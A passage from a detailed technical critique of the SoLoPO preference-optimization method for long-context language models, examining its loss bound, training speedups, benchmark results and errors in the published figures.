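| Total | −0.71 | +2.00 |

The preference part's gradient has magnitude $\beta$ times a weight below one, so when $\alpha$ is at least 1 it is always smaller than the consistency term's gradient, which has magnitude $\alpha\beta$. Treating the short-input score as a fixed target would remove the −2.00, but the published loss does not do this.

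Stable short-context performance is better explained by the fact that both scores come from the same parameters. When an update moves both scores by the same amount, the consistency pushes of −2.00 and +2.00 cancel, and the remaining +1.29 from the preference part raises both. The preference part sets the common level of the two scores, while the consistency term controls the gap between them. How far the short-input score falls or rises depends on how closely the two scores move together, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

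### Why the term covers only the chosen answer

The theorem's distance covers both the chosen and the rejected answer. Sun and colleagues tested a version of the loss that also covers both, but they prefer the version that covers only the chosen answer, for three reasons.

The policy never has to run over the long document with the rejected answer, which saves compute by leaving only one long sequence per update. The paper's code, which the GitHub user shs910 describes in *Short-to-Long Preference Optimization (SoLoPO) for Efficient Long-Context Alignment*, skips that run by default.

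Another reason is that a rejected answer may not use the evidence at all. For example, "the passages do not give a founding date" contains nothing that the policy could learn to locate in a longer text. Training the policy to assign this answer the same reward at both lengths might even weaken its ability to find evidence.

The third reason concerns the direction of the pull. Both answers come from the short input, and answers sampled from one distribution tend to be more probable under it than under another. Formally, the KL divergence between the short-input and long-input distributions is never negative:

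$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{short}})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{short}}) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{long}})\big] \ge 0$$

Closing this gap for the chosen answer raises its probability on the long input, as intended. Doing so for the rejected answer raises its probability too, and no other part of the loss directly lowers that probability.

The inequality holds on average, so it doesn't prove that most individual answers satisfy it. Sun and colleagues therefore checked 100 pairs that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had produced from 1K-token inputs. They padded the inputs to eight lengths between 4K and 32K tokens. At every length, every chosen and rejected answer was at least as probable on the short input as on the padded one.

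The check describes the model before training, when the argument is strongest. Suppose a rejected answer starts with an average log-probability of −0.7 on the short input and −0.8 on the long one. If the preference part lowers the short-input log-probability to −1.1, a consistency term on the rejected answer would lower the long-input one too, as desired. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point, writing that if the two-answer version reached perfect consistency, lowering the rejected answer's probability on short inputs would also lower it on long inputs.

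The harm should therefore come early in training, and the ORPO training curves show this. When the consistency term was applied to both answers, the rejected answer's probability on long inputs first rose and only later fell. The long-input margin stayed below that of the chosen-only version throughout training and settled much lower. The chosen-only version also scored higher on benchmarks.

### An assumption that cannot hold in both directions

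Jensen's inequality applies to one pair with a fixed label. The theorem concerns expectations over preferences, so its proof also has to allow for a judge that prefers one answer given the excerpt and the other given the document. Sun and colleagues assume that extra irrelevant text makes the better answer harder to recognise:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x_{\text{long}}) \le p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x_{\text{short}})$$

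Here $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability under an optimal reward.

This assumed inequality cannot hold strictly for both orders of a pair, because the two probabilities sum to one. If the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability 0.9 on the short input and 0.8 on the long one, it prefers B to A with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, so the inequality holds only for A over B.

The published proof needs each pair of answers to count in both orders. It draws two answers from a common pool and weights each ordered pair by the probability that the judge prefers the first answer, so both "A over B" and "B over A" contribute to the average. It then replaces the long-input weights with the short-input weights, on the grounds that this can only increase the total.

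With the margin of 0.8 from the earlier example, tripled to 2.4, the losses are 0.09 for A over B and 2.49 for B over A. Their weighted average is

- 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 2.49 ≈ 0.57 with the long-input weights;
- 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 2.49 ≈ 0.33 with the short-input weights.

The replacement lowers the total, so this step of the proof fails. The shortfall grows in proportion to the margin while the theorem's constant stays fixed, so the final inequality can also fail for a policy with large margins and the same rewards at both lengths.

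Restricting the average to one order would not repair the proof as written, because the later step that merges the two cross-length terms into one distance relies on both answers coming from the same pool.

Only equality satisfies the assumption in both orders. We would also expect equality from an ideal judge when the short input contains everything relevant. For example, adding unrelated passages doesn't change the fact that the university was founded in 1960.

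Sun and colleagues checked the assumption with the padding experiment from the opening section, using the trained policy to estimate the optimal reward. The inequality held for 80.6% of pairs at 8K tokens and about 95% from 24K onwards. They regard these proportions as substantial support for the assumption, given the likely errors in the estimated rewards.

The experiment tested each pair in one order only. Whenever the margin shrank, the pair satisfied the inequality in the tested order and violated it in the reverse order. The assumption also concerns an optimal reward, but the experiment used a stand-in deliberately chosen to be susceptible to noise. The experiment shows that a policy trained on short inputs becomes less certain as text is added. That is a reason to want a consistency term, but it does not establish the assumption the proof needs.

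### A bound that needs no assumption

SoLoPO's training data make the assumption unnecessary. A match with the known answer decides which response is better, and the label stays the same at both lengths. Jensen's inequality then holds for each labelled pair. Each cross-length term has its own bound, because $f(z) \le |z| + \log 2$ for every $z$. This gives

$$f(m_{\text{long}}) \le \tfrac{1}{3} f(3m_{\text{short}}) + |d_w| + |d_l| + \tfrac{2}{3}\log 2$$

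In the example, the right side is 0.03 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.46 = 1.09, compared with an actual loss of 0.44.

The constant does not affect the gradient, but it weakens the guarantee. With no shifts, the short-input and long-input margins are equal, so a very large short-input margin brings the true long-input loss close to zero. The bound still allows a loss of 0.46, equivalent to only 63% confidence in the better answer. With SimPO's target margin of 1.4, the theorem's constant rises to 1.08.

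A simpler argument removes the constant. The slope of $f$ lies between −1 and 0, so reducing a margin by some amount raises the loss by at most that amount. The two margins differ by $d_w - d_l$, and therefore

$$f(m_{\text{long}}) \le f(m_{\text{short}}) + |d_w| + |d_l|$$

For the example, this gives 0.37 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.97. The simpler bound is always at least as tight as the one with the constant, because $f(m)$ never exceeds $\tfrac{1}{3}f(3m) + \tfrac{2}{3}\log 2$.

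The full theoretical losses in the paper's appendix triple the margin inside $f$ and multiply the distance by 3, but the experiments omit these factors. They keep the settings of the original methods, with $\beta$ at 0.1 for DPO and 2.0 for SimPO. Tripling the margin has the same effect as tripling $\beta$ in DPO, and in SimPO if the target margin is adjusted to match, so for these two methods the omission amounts to a different choice of settings. ORPO's log-odds have no such coefficient. The simpler bound has no factor of 3 for any of the methods, and it supports the preference part as used in the experiments, with any $\alpha$ of at least 1, provided that the consistency term covers both answers.

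Sun and colleagues argue that a tighter bound should also train better. They replaced the distance $|z|$ with the looser $|z| + \sin(z) + 1$ and mostly got lower scores. But the looser function is also twice as steep near zero, which has much the same effect as doubling $\alpha$ for small gaps. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a looser bound from that of a larger $\alpha$.

### What goes missing with the rejected answer

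The chosen-only loss leaves out $|d_l|$, and without it the bound can fail. Suppose the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers are −0.5 and −3.5 on the short input, but −0.5 and −0.3 on the long one. The consistency term is zero because the chosen answer's reward is the same on both inputs. The short-input margin is 3, so the total training loss is 0.05 (ignoring any target margin). But on the long input the rejected answer has the higher reward, and the loss is 0.80.

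Such a case requires the rejected answer's reward to be higher on the long input. If it is the same or lower there, the long-input margin can fall only through the chosen answer, and

$$f(m_{\text{long}}) \le f(m_{\text{short}}) + |d_w| \qquad \text{when } d_l \le 0$$

The original example meets this condition, with a bound of 0.37 + 0.4 = 0.77.

The check on 100 pairs therefore supports the chosen-only loss more directly than the KL argument does. Before training, every rejected answer was at least as probable on the short input as on the long one. SimPO's and ORPO's rewards rise with an answer's probability, so $d_l$ started at zero or below for every pair.

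It is less certain that this remains true during training. The preference part lowers the rejected answer's reward on the short input, but the reward on the long input may fall by less. If the reward falls by 3 on the short input and by 1 on the long one, $d_l$ rises by 2 and can become positive. In the ORPO training curves, the rejected answer's probability on long inputs did fall, so at least part of the effect carried over. Comparing the falls at both lengths would test the condition. The released code prevents this comparison by default because it skips the rejected answer's long pass, which shs910 notes stops users from observing changes in that answer's reward.

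### Reference scores inside an absolute value

DPO raises a further problem because its reward also contains the reference model's score. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 on the short input and −35 on the long one, as in the LongPO example. Let $g$ be the policy's own gap, its log-probability on the short input minus that on the long input. DPO's full consistency term is then

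$$\alpha\beta\,|g - 15|$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $g$ is 15 and the term is zero. The full term keeps the gap at 15 rather than pushing the policy to close it.

In their analysis, Sun and colleagues drop the reference scores and treat the DPO term as equivalent to SimPO's, which leaves

$$\alpha\beta\,|g|$$

Their reason is that the reference scores don't depend on the parameters being trained. That would be a good enough reason if the constant were added to the loss, since it would disappear from the gradient. But here the constant is inside an absolute value, so it moves the minimum. When $g$ is between 0 and 15, the two versions push it in opposite directions.

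Suppose training on short inputs raises the chosen answer's log-probability on those inputs from −20 to −17. The table shows where each version of the term is smallest after this change.

| Version of the consistency term | Preferred gap | Long-input log-probability at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| With reference scores | 15 | −32 |
| Without reference scores | 0 | −17 |

The shortened version fits the stated purpose much better, because the full version would preserve the reference model's weakness on long inputs.

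The shortened term can also be reconciled with the bound. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by a function of the input. SoLoPO has one preference pair per input, so the reference model's score for the chosen answer, $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, is such a function. Adding it to the rewards of both answers leaves every margin unchanged and turns the chosen answer's reward into $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. The shortened term is an exact consistency term for this equivalent reward.

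The rejected answer's reward changes too. With $\beta = 0.1$, the added quantity is −2.0 on the short input and −3.5 on the long one. At the start of training, $d_l$ is therefore −1.5, which satisfies the condition for the chosen-only bound with some margin.

Preference data determine the difference between two rewards on one input but not how rewards on different inputs should compare, which limits what consistency can mean. Sun and colleagues also have to drop the unknown normalising sum $Z(x)$ from the distance, although it differs between the short and long inputs and cancels only within a single input. Without reference scores, consistency becomes a requirement on probabilities, supported by the redundancy hypothesis that if the extra text is irrelevant, the answer should be equally probable with or without it.

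For a labelled pair, SoLoPO's loss is therefore still a theoretical upper bound on the full-length loss, provided that $\alpha$ is at least 1 and the rejected answer's reward does not rise with length. This bound cannot show that the split loss trains a better model than full-length training, which minimizes the long-input loss directly.

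## What the split loss saves, and what it does to accuracy

Sun and colleagues timed SoLoPO against ordinary full-length training and tested the resulting models on long and short tasks. With 1K-token excerpts and 8K-token documents, SoLoPO cut training time by 25% to 42%, and it doubled the maximum document length that fit in memory. It also raised accuracy on long inputs a lot for SimPO and ORPO but only a little for DPO. Errors in some of the published figures change the size of these gains.

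### The speedup formula

Full-length training runs the policy over the document twice, once with each answer. SoLoPO runs it over the document once, with the chosen answer, and over the excerpt twice. Let $N$ be the length of the long input and $\rho N$ that of the short one. Sun and colleagues assume that the compute for a pass grows with the square of its length, which gives

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{2N^2}{N^2 + 2(\rho N)^2} = \frac{2}{1 + 2\rho^2}$$

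The speedup approaches 2 as the excerpt shrinks but can't exceed it, because one long pass always remains. SoLoPO saves compute when $\rho$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%.

At the lengths in these experiments, the assumption is too favourable. Attention accounts for only a tenth of Qwen2.5-7B's compute at 8K tokens, and the rest grows in proportion to length. If all of it did, the speedup would be

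$$\frac{2N}{N + 2\rho N} = \frac{2}{1 + 2\rho}$$

and SoLoPO would save compute only when $\rho$ is below 50%. For $\rho = 1/8$, the quadratic formula gives 1.94 and the linear one 1.60. Counting Qwen2.5-7B's actual operations gives 1.63 at 8K. At 128K, with the same $\rho$, it gives 1.81.

### Measured times

The timing runs trained Qwen2.5-7B with ORPO on four 80 GB A100 GPUs. The excerpt was always 1K tokens long. Some runs used offloading, which frees GPU memory by moving weights and optimizer data to the computer's main memory but slows training.

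| Long input | SoLoPO's offloading | Full-length, minutes | SoLoPO, minutes | Speedup | Linear formula | Quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | Off | 72.5 | 66.6 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 8K | On | 145.1 | 109.4 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.94 |
| 8K | Off | 145.1 | 83.6 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 1.94 |
| 12K | On | 236.0 | 144.2 | 1.64 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| 16K | On | Out of memory | 179.2 | | | |
| 19K | On | Out of memory | 206.0 | | | |

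The best-known figure, a 42% saving at 8K, comes from the third row. It falls between the two formulas' estimates partly by coincidence, because the full-length run almost certainly used offloading. Even with offloading, full-length training in a separate test could not go beyond 9K tokens. Without it, each GPU would have had to hold up to 34 GB more of weights and optimizer data, and an 8K run would hardly have fit.

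SoLoPO therefore saved about 36 minutes by processing less text and another 26 minutes because it no longer needed offloading. The second saving depends on the hardware, since full-length training could also run without offloading on GPUs with more memory. When both methods used the same settings at 9K, SoLoPO took 26% less time, close to the 25% in the second row.

A speedup of 1.33 is well below even the linear formula's prediction, mainly because short passes use a GPU inefficiently. Ordinary ORPO took 54 minutes on 1K inputs and only a third longer on 4K inputs. With offloading on, SoLoPO's time rose by about 35 minutes for every extra 4K tokens. Extrapolating to a document of zero length gives about 40 minutes for the short passes and fixed overheads, which is over a third of the total at 8K. Those 40 minutes are a smaller share of the total for longer documents, so the saving reached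 39% at 12K.

DPO gained more. At 9K, SoLoPO cut its run time by 52%, a speedup of 2.08, which is above the supposed maximum of 2. The formula leaves out the reference model. Full-length DPO takes 8 units of work per pair, where one unit is a forward pass over the long input. With the shortened consistency term, SoLoPO never runs the reference model over the document, so it takes 3 units for the policy's long pass and $8\rho$ for everything on the excerpt:

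$$\frac{8}{3 + 8\rho}$$

For $\rho = 1/9$, this is 2.06, or 1.96 with activation checkpointing, and the maximum is 2.67. But storing the reference scores in advance removes this extra advantage, because full-length DPO then takes no more compute than ORPO.

The times for Qwen2.5-14B on eight H20 GPUs look like such a case. Full-length DPO took 249 minutes and full-length ORPO took 248, although DPO's reference model passes should have added at least a quarter to the compute. SoLoPO took 172 minutes with DPO and 170 with ORPO, 31% less in each case.

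### Memory

With offloading on for both methods, SoLoPO raised the longest trainable input from 9K to 19K tokens. This roughly twofold increase is expected, because full-length training holds the activations for two copies of the document in memory and SoLoPO holds them for one.

Full-length training can get most of the same benefit by running a separate backward pass for each answer, which requires one extra forward pass. Sun and colleagues processed the two long sequences one after the other in their 12K baseline, but that baseline still ran out of memory at 16K. For longer inputs, they would have had to split each sequence across GPUs.

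### If full-length training processes the document once

All these comparisons use a baseline that processes the document once per answer. With prefix sharing, full-length training also needs only one long pass. SoLoPO then takes more compute than full-length training, because it has to process the excerpt as well.

If we use the linear formula with $\rho = 1/8$ and ignore the short answers, SoLoPO takes $1 + 2\rho = 1.25$ times as much compute as the shared baseline for SimPO or ORPO. Sharing the excerpt between its two short passes would lower the ratio to 1.125. The exception is DPO without stored reference scores, where SoLoPO takes 3.5 units and the shared baseline takes 4, so SoLoPO uses an eighth less compute. SoLoPO also loses its memory advantage over the shared baseline, because each method keeps one long sequence.

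Sun and colleagues did not run this comparison, and in practice prefix sharing has delivered less than its ideal speedup. Still, the training-time savings above are relative to a baseline that wastes half its computation. Against a more efficient baseline, the remaining advantages would be the lower compute needed to sample from short inputs and any gain in accuracy.

### Accuracy against full-length training

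The full-length baseline trains on MuSiQue preference pairs sampled from long inputs, while SoLoPO trains on pairs sampled from short ones, so the two differ in their training answers as well as their losses.

The next table gives scores for question answering on *LongBench* and RULER. RULER's average covers inputs of 4K, 8K, 16K and 32K tokens. In each pair of numbers, full-length training comes first and SoLoPO second.

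| Model and preference loss | *LongBench* | RULER, average | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 46.9 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 62.8 | 53.2 → 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 44.6 → 48.4 | 57.5 → 63.9 | 47.2 → 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORPO | 45.3 (doubtful) → 49.5 | 55.1 → 65.1 | 45.6 → 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 45.4 → 46.3 | 58.9 → 61.3 | 53.2 → 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 51.6 → 52.5 | 67.6 → 68.5 | 59.8 → 62.0 |
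| Qwen2.5-14B, SimPO | 51.4 → 52.0 | 64.2 → 66.7 | 56.9 → 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ORPO | 50.8 → 52.8 | 62.0 → 66.5 | 52.8 → 60.8 |

(The paper prints 53.4 as the *LongBench* average for SoLoPO with DPO on the 14B model, but its two component scores, 37.8 and 67.2, average 52.5.)

SoLoPO scores higher than the baseline in every cell, and in every row its lead on RULER is wider at 32K than on average. Sun and colleagues expected a smaller gain for Llama because 32K is a quarter of its context window and the model may already handle that length well.

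SoLoPO with DPO leads full-length DPO by less than a point on *LongBench* and on RULER's average. Each of *LongBench*'s multi-document tests has 200 questions, and since most answers are scored as either right or wrong, a test's score has a standard error of around 3 points, so leads this small mean little. The leads also disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced the absolute value in the consistency term with a looser function. SoLoPO with DPO then scored 46.5 on *LongBench* and 61.4 on RULER, below full-length DPO on both.

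SoLoPO's lead over full-length training is larger with SimPO and ORPO than with DPO, mainly because the full-length SimPO and ORPO baselines are weak. On the 7B model, all three versions of SoLoPO score within half a point of each other at 32K, while the baselines range from 45.6 to 53.2. On RULER, full-length SimPO and ORPO did worse than imitation of answers sampled from the long inputs, which scored 59.5. The imitation runs used a learning rate ten times as high, so the preference runs may have been undertrained. SoLoPO with ORPO leads full-length ORPO by 10.0 points on RULER, but it leads full-length DPO, the best full-length model, by 2.9.

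Much of the improvement over the untrained model has little to do with length. SoLoPO with ORPO raised the 7B model's RULER score by 22.7 points at 32K, but also by 16.9 points at 4K, where there are far fewer distractors. Training on thousands of similar questions teaches a model how to reason through them and how to phrase the final answer. This makes it less surprising that the trained 7B model scored about the same on *LongBench* as the untrained Qwen2.5-72B (49.5 and 49.4).

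The gains extend beyond MuSiQue, which appears in both benchmarks. On RULER's questions from SQuAD, a reading test where each question can be answered from one passage, SoLoPO raised the average from 57.4 to 67.6 with SimPO and from 56.5 to 66.9 with ORPO. The gain with DPO was smaller, from 64.4 to 65.5.

At 4K, SoLoPO with DPO scored 66.4 and full-length DPO scored 71.0, the largest loss for SoLoPO in these tests. The consistency term may be one cause, because it pulls down short-input scores and this run gave it a weight of $\alpha = 3$. The 14B model, with $\alpha = 1$, lost only 0.4 points at 4K. But Llama lost nothing with $\alpha = 4$, so the weight can't be the whole explanation.

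### Longer documents and short tasks

*LongBench v2* tests the models on much longer inputs, and its multiple-choice format makes the wording of an answer matter less. Sun and colleagues used YaRN to rescale Qwen2.5-7B's position encoding so that the model could handle these inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and preference loss | Untrained | Full-length | SoLoPO |
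|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 29.3 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 29.3 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORPO | 29.3 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 32.5 | 32.1 | 34.7 |

Full-length training on MuSiQue either did not help or lowered the score, in one case almost to the 25% expected from guessing. SoLoPO beat the untrained model each time, but its 1.7-point gain with SimPO is too small to be convincing. The published standard deviations, 0.3 to 1.3 points here, come from repeated runs of the same trained model on the same questions, so they leave out the error from the choice of questions. With 503 questions, that standard error is about 2 points.

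DPO has the smallest lead on RULER and the highest score here. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reference model helps it generalize, but the ranking of the three losses changes so much between benchmarks that it is hard to recommend one.

Neither SoLoPO nor full-length training lowered scores much on short tasks. The untrained 7B model averaged 48.6 over five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. After SoLoPO, the average was 48.1 with DPO, 49.0 with SimPO and 48.8 with ORPO. After full-length training, it was 49.0, 48.6 and 48.6 respectively, so SoLoPO has no advantage here. With DPO, SoLoPO did slightly worse than full-length training, particularly in mathematics, where it lowered the score from 36.9 to 35.6 while full-length training raised it to 38.0.

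### What the split itself contributes

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the answers, Sun and colleagues also used SoLoPO's pairs in ordinary training, with the whole document as input. The table compares the two uses of the pairs on NIAH-Plus, the test with planted documents and fictional names, at lengths up to 128K tokens.

| Model and preference loss | Untrained | Pairs scored on the long input | SoLoPO |
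|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.1 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 44.1 | 52.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORPO | 44.1 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 32.4 | 43.1 | 48.4 |

With DPO and ORPO on the 7B model, using the pairs directly achieved more than 80% of SoLoPO's gain. SimPO benefited far more from the split, since direct use left its multi-document score barely above the untrained model's. For Llama, SoLoPO's whole advantage came from multi-document questions, where it scored 53.0 and direct use scored 42.6. Both scored about 44 on single-document questions.

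The quality of the answers also affects accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B with ORPO, direct use of the short-input pairs improved NIAH-Plus scores more than full-length training on pairs sampled from the long inputs. Both runs score the answers on the long input with the same loss, so the better answers must explain the difference. Sun and colleagues report that SoLoPO also beat direct use on LongBench and RULER with all three losses.

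A second ablation applied the consistency term to both answers, as the theory requires. This version beat full-length training with SimPO and ORPO but fell slightly short of it with DPO. The version that applied the term only to the chosen answer did better in every comparison.

The weight $\alpha$ has a clear optimum for each model and loss, but most of the values Sun and colleagues tried still beat full-length training. They used 1 for the 14B model without searching for a separate value, so that model's smaller gains may be the fairest estimate of what a developer would get without tuning.

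### SoLoPO and LongPO on the same pairs

Sun and colleagues compared SoLoPO with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with LongPO, one released by Chen and colleagues and the other retrained on SoLoPO's pairs.

| Training | *LongBench* | RULER, average | *LongBench v2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongPO, released model | 32.9 | 45.9 | 33.3 |
| LongPO, SoLoPO's pairs | 43.7 | 52.2 | 29.6 |
| Full-length DPO | 46.9 | 62.2 | 29.7 |
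| SoLoPO with DPO | 47.8 | 62.8 | 35.2 |

SoLoPO with DPO wins on all three tests, although its lead over the released LongPO model on *LongBench v2* is within the margin of error. On that test, SoLoPO with ORPO does no better than the released model, and SoLoPO with SimPO does worse.

In the second row, LongPO scored 10 points lower on RULER than ordinary DPO, which is surprising because Chen and colleagues found the opposite order. Except for the batch size, the rerun used the LongPO code's default settings, which were meant for a larger set of longer documents. It is a fair test of LongPO as released, but the reversal is so large that poor settings seem a likelier cause than the loss.

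One practical advantage of SoLoPO is that it trained normally on Qwen2.5-14B with all three losses, whereas Zhang and colleagues could not get LongPO to converge on that model.

### Errors in the published figures

In the *LongBench* results for Qwen2.5-7B, the ORPO models have exactly the same scores as the plain imitation models on all six tests, both when trained on full-length inputs and when trained only on short ones. On RULER, the same pairs of models differ by 4 to 8 points. Twelve exact matches can hardly be chance, so someone probably copied one set of rows over the other. The Llama rows do not have this problem.

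If the imitation scores are the genuine ones, ordinary ORPO has no valid *LongBench* result on the 7B model, and SoLoPO's 4.2-point gain over it has no basis. The code is public, as shs910 notes in the repository, and the timings above suggest that retraining the baseline would take about ten GPU-hours.

The headline gains on *LongBench* also mix two baselines. Sun and colleagues give improvements of 0.9, 4.3 and 10.9 points for DPO, SimPO and ORPO. Only the first is a comparison with full-length training. The other two subtract the scores of models trained on short inputs alone:

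| Preference loss | Published gain | Baseline used | Gain over full-length training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.9 | Full-length | 0.9 |
| SimPO | 4.3 | Short-only | 3.8 |
| ORPO | 10.9 | Short-only, from a duplicated row | 4.2, also from a duplicated row |

Another problem is that Sun and colleagues used *LongBench* for tuning as well as testing. For every method, including the baselines, they kept the checkpoint with the best *LongBench* score. But SoLoPO had an additional setting, $\alpha$, which they chose by the same score on the 7B and 8B models, so it had more chances to do well on this benchmark. RULER isn't a fully independent test either, because it shares two of its three question sources with *LongBench*.

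The timing results contain a smaller error. The text gives the 39% saving for inputs of 16K tokens, but the table gives it for 12K. The table must be right, because full-length training ran out of memory at 16K and so produced no time to compare against.

The results on benchmarks other than *LongBench* are more convincing. At 32K on RULER, SoLoPO is ahead by 2 to 12 points for all seven combinations of model and loss. It also beats full-length training in all four comparisons on *LongBench v2*, and direct use of the same pairs in all four on NIAH-Plus. These are single training runs on related models, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one gap. For DPO, the evidence of higher accuracy comes from RULER's longer inputs and *LongBench v2*.

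### A rerun on other documents

*SPELL* (2025) retrained SoLoPO and LongPO on a different collection of texts, including web pages and financial reports. The paper introduces a competing method in which one model writes questions about documents, answers them, checks the answers, and is then trained on the results with reinforcement learning.

For the two preference methods, the short input was five documents chosen at random from a larger set, and the long input was the full set. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote a question and an answer from the five documents, then answered the question again from the full set. Only questions whose two answers matched stayed in the data. This check makes it more likely that the added documents were irrelevant, or at least that they didn't change the answer.

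The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with inputs cut to 16K tokens. DocMath requires calculations from financial reports, and Frames requires combining facts from Wikipedia.

| Training | DocMath | Frames | *LongBench*, multi-document | *LongBench v2* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 40.3 | 45.1 | 29.0 | 38.2 |
| LongPO | 41.4 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 42.8 |
| SoLoPO | 45.3 | 43.9 | 56.0 | 31.6 | 44.2 |
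| Reinforcement learning with known answers | 45.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 30.1 | 45.9 |
| QwenLong-L1 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 46.1 |
| Self-play reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 46.7 | 63.1 | 33.2 | 47.2 |

SoLoPO again improved on the untrained model on every test, this time without training on MuSiQue. Its average lead over LongPO shrank to 1.4 points, and LongPO was slightly ahead on two of the four tests. This suggests that the much larger gap in Sun and colleagues' experiments came partly from the settings.

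The three reinforcement learning methods scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than SoLoPO on average. One of them, QwenLong-L1, lengthens its training inputs in stages. But all three must generate new answers from the long documents throughout training. The self-play method took about eight hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 64 GPU-hours, with inputs of up to 16K tokens. SoLoPO needs about 12 GPU-hours at that length by Sun and colleagues' timings, plus the time to sample its preference pairs from short inputs. The datasets differ in size, so the comparison is only rough.

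The comparison in *SPELL* has no full-length DPO, SimPO or ORPO baseline, so it does not show whether the split loss beats ordinary training on the same documents. Zhang and colleagues' paper on OPSDL describes SoLoPO but compares OPSDL only with imitation and LongPO.

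## Training with no long inputs at all

SoLoPO still runs the policy over the whole document once in every update. Removing that pass leaves ordinary preference optimization on excerpts, and an update then takes the same compute whether the excerpt came from a document of 8K tokens or 800K. In Sun and colleagues' timing runs, ORPO on 1K inputs alone took about half to two-thirds as long as SoLoPO with 8K documents.

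### Excerpts without the document

Sun and colleagues trained short-only baselines on SoLoPO's preference pairs and its short inputs (1.1K tokens on average), without the consistency term.

| Model and preference loss | *LongBench*, short-only | *LongBench*, full-length | RULER, short-only | RULER, full-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 43.2 | 46.9 | 56.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 44.1 | 44.6 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
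| Qwen2.5-7B, ORPO | | | 57.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 44.1 | 45.4 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 51.6 | 51.6 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SimPO | 50.9 | 51.4 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ORPO | 51.6 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

(The two empty cells would hold the *LongBench* scores that duplicate those of the imitation models.)

Every model trained only on short inputs did much better than it had before preference training. With DPO, short-only training gave the 7B model about 70% of the improvement that full-length training gave it on both benchmarks. The 14B model did no worse with short-only training than with full-length training on LongBench, but scored 3.5 points lower on RULER. With SimPO and ORPO, short-only and full-length training gave similar results, but full-length training with these two losses was weak, so the similarity is weaker evidence that short inputs are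 enough. SoLoPO beat short-only training in every comparison, by 2.6 to 8.0 points on RULER.

The RULER scores of the 7B model at each length show where short-only DPO falls behind:

| Qwen2.5-7B | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 34.6 |
| Short-only DPO | 70.9 | 63.3 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Full-length DPO | 71.0 | 64.2 | 60.6 | 53.2 |

Training on 1.1K inputs carried over almost fully to inputs seven times as long. At 16K, however, the short-only model scored 15 points below the full-length model. The full-length model's training data stopped at 8K, yet it lost less than 4 points between 8K and 16K. Oddly, the short-only model scored lower at 16K than at 32K. The SimPO version has the same dip, and Sun and colleagues do not explain it.

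The full-length models also learned from different answers, sampled from the long inputs. NIAH-Plus gives a cleaner comparison because Sun and colleagues used it, at lengths up to 128K, to test three ways of training on the same short-input pairs. Short-only training raised the 7B model's score from 44.1 to 58.0 with DPO, 57.2 with SimPO and 52.1 with ORPO. These gains are 65%, 59% and 36% of SoLoPO's. With SimPO, training on the same pairs with the full document as input reached 52.7, less than short-only training.

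On *LongBench v2*, short-only training lowered the 7B model's score from 29.3% to 25.5% with DPO and 24.6% with SimPO, about the score expected from guessing. ORPO left it unchanged. Training on full-length inputs with SimPO or ORPO gave scores almost as low, so the narrow training set of MuSiQue questions is at least as likely a cause as the lack of long inputs.

### What model developers report

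Large developers have also used short preference pairs for models with long context windows, but only after using other methods to teach those models to handle long inputs.

Meta extended Llama 3's context window to 128K tokens in the final stage of pre-training (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Fine-tuning on short examples alone then significantly reduced performance on long inputs. Meta fixed this by adding synthetic examples of 16K to 128K tokens. For question answering, an earlier Llama model wrote each question and answer from an 8K-token chunk of a document, and Meta trained Llama 3 on them with the whole document as input.

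The DPO stage that followed used only short pairs. Meta's developers saw no harm to long-input performance if the fine-tuned model was good at long tasks. They suspect this is because DPO took fewer update steps than fine-tuning. They published no scores for this comparison, and their finding of no harm is weaker than a finding that short pairs improved long-input performance.

In *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did measure an improvement. They trained three models with context windows of up to 1 million tokens, then finished training with a method similar to DPO, using preference pairs of at most 8,192 tokens. The table gives scores out of 10 on LongBench-Chat, the instruction-following test.

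| Model | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 |
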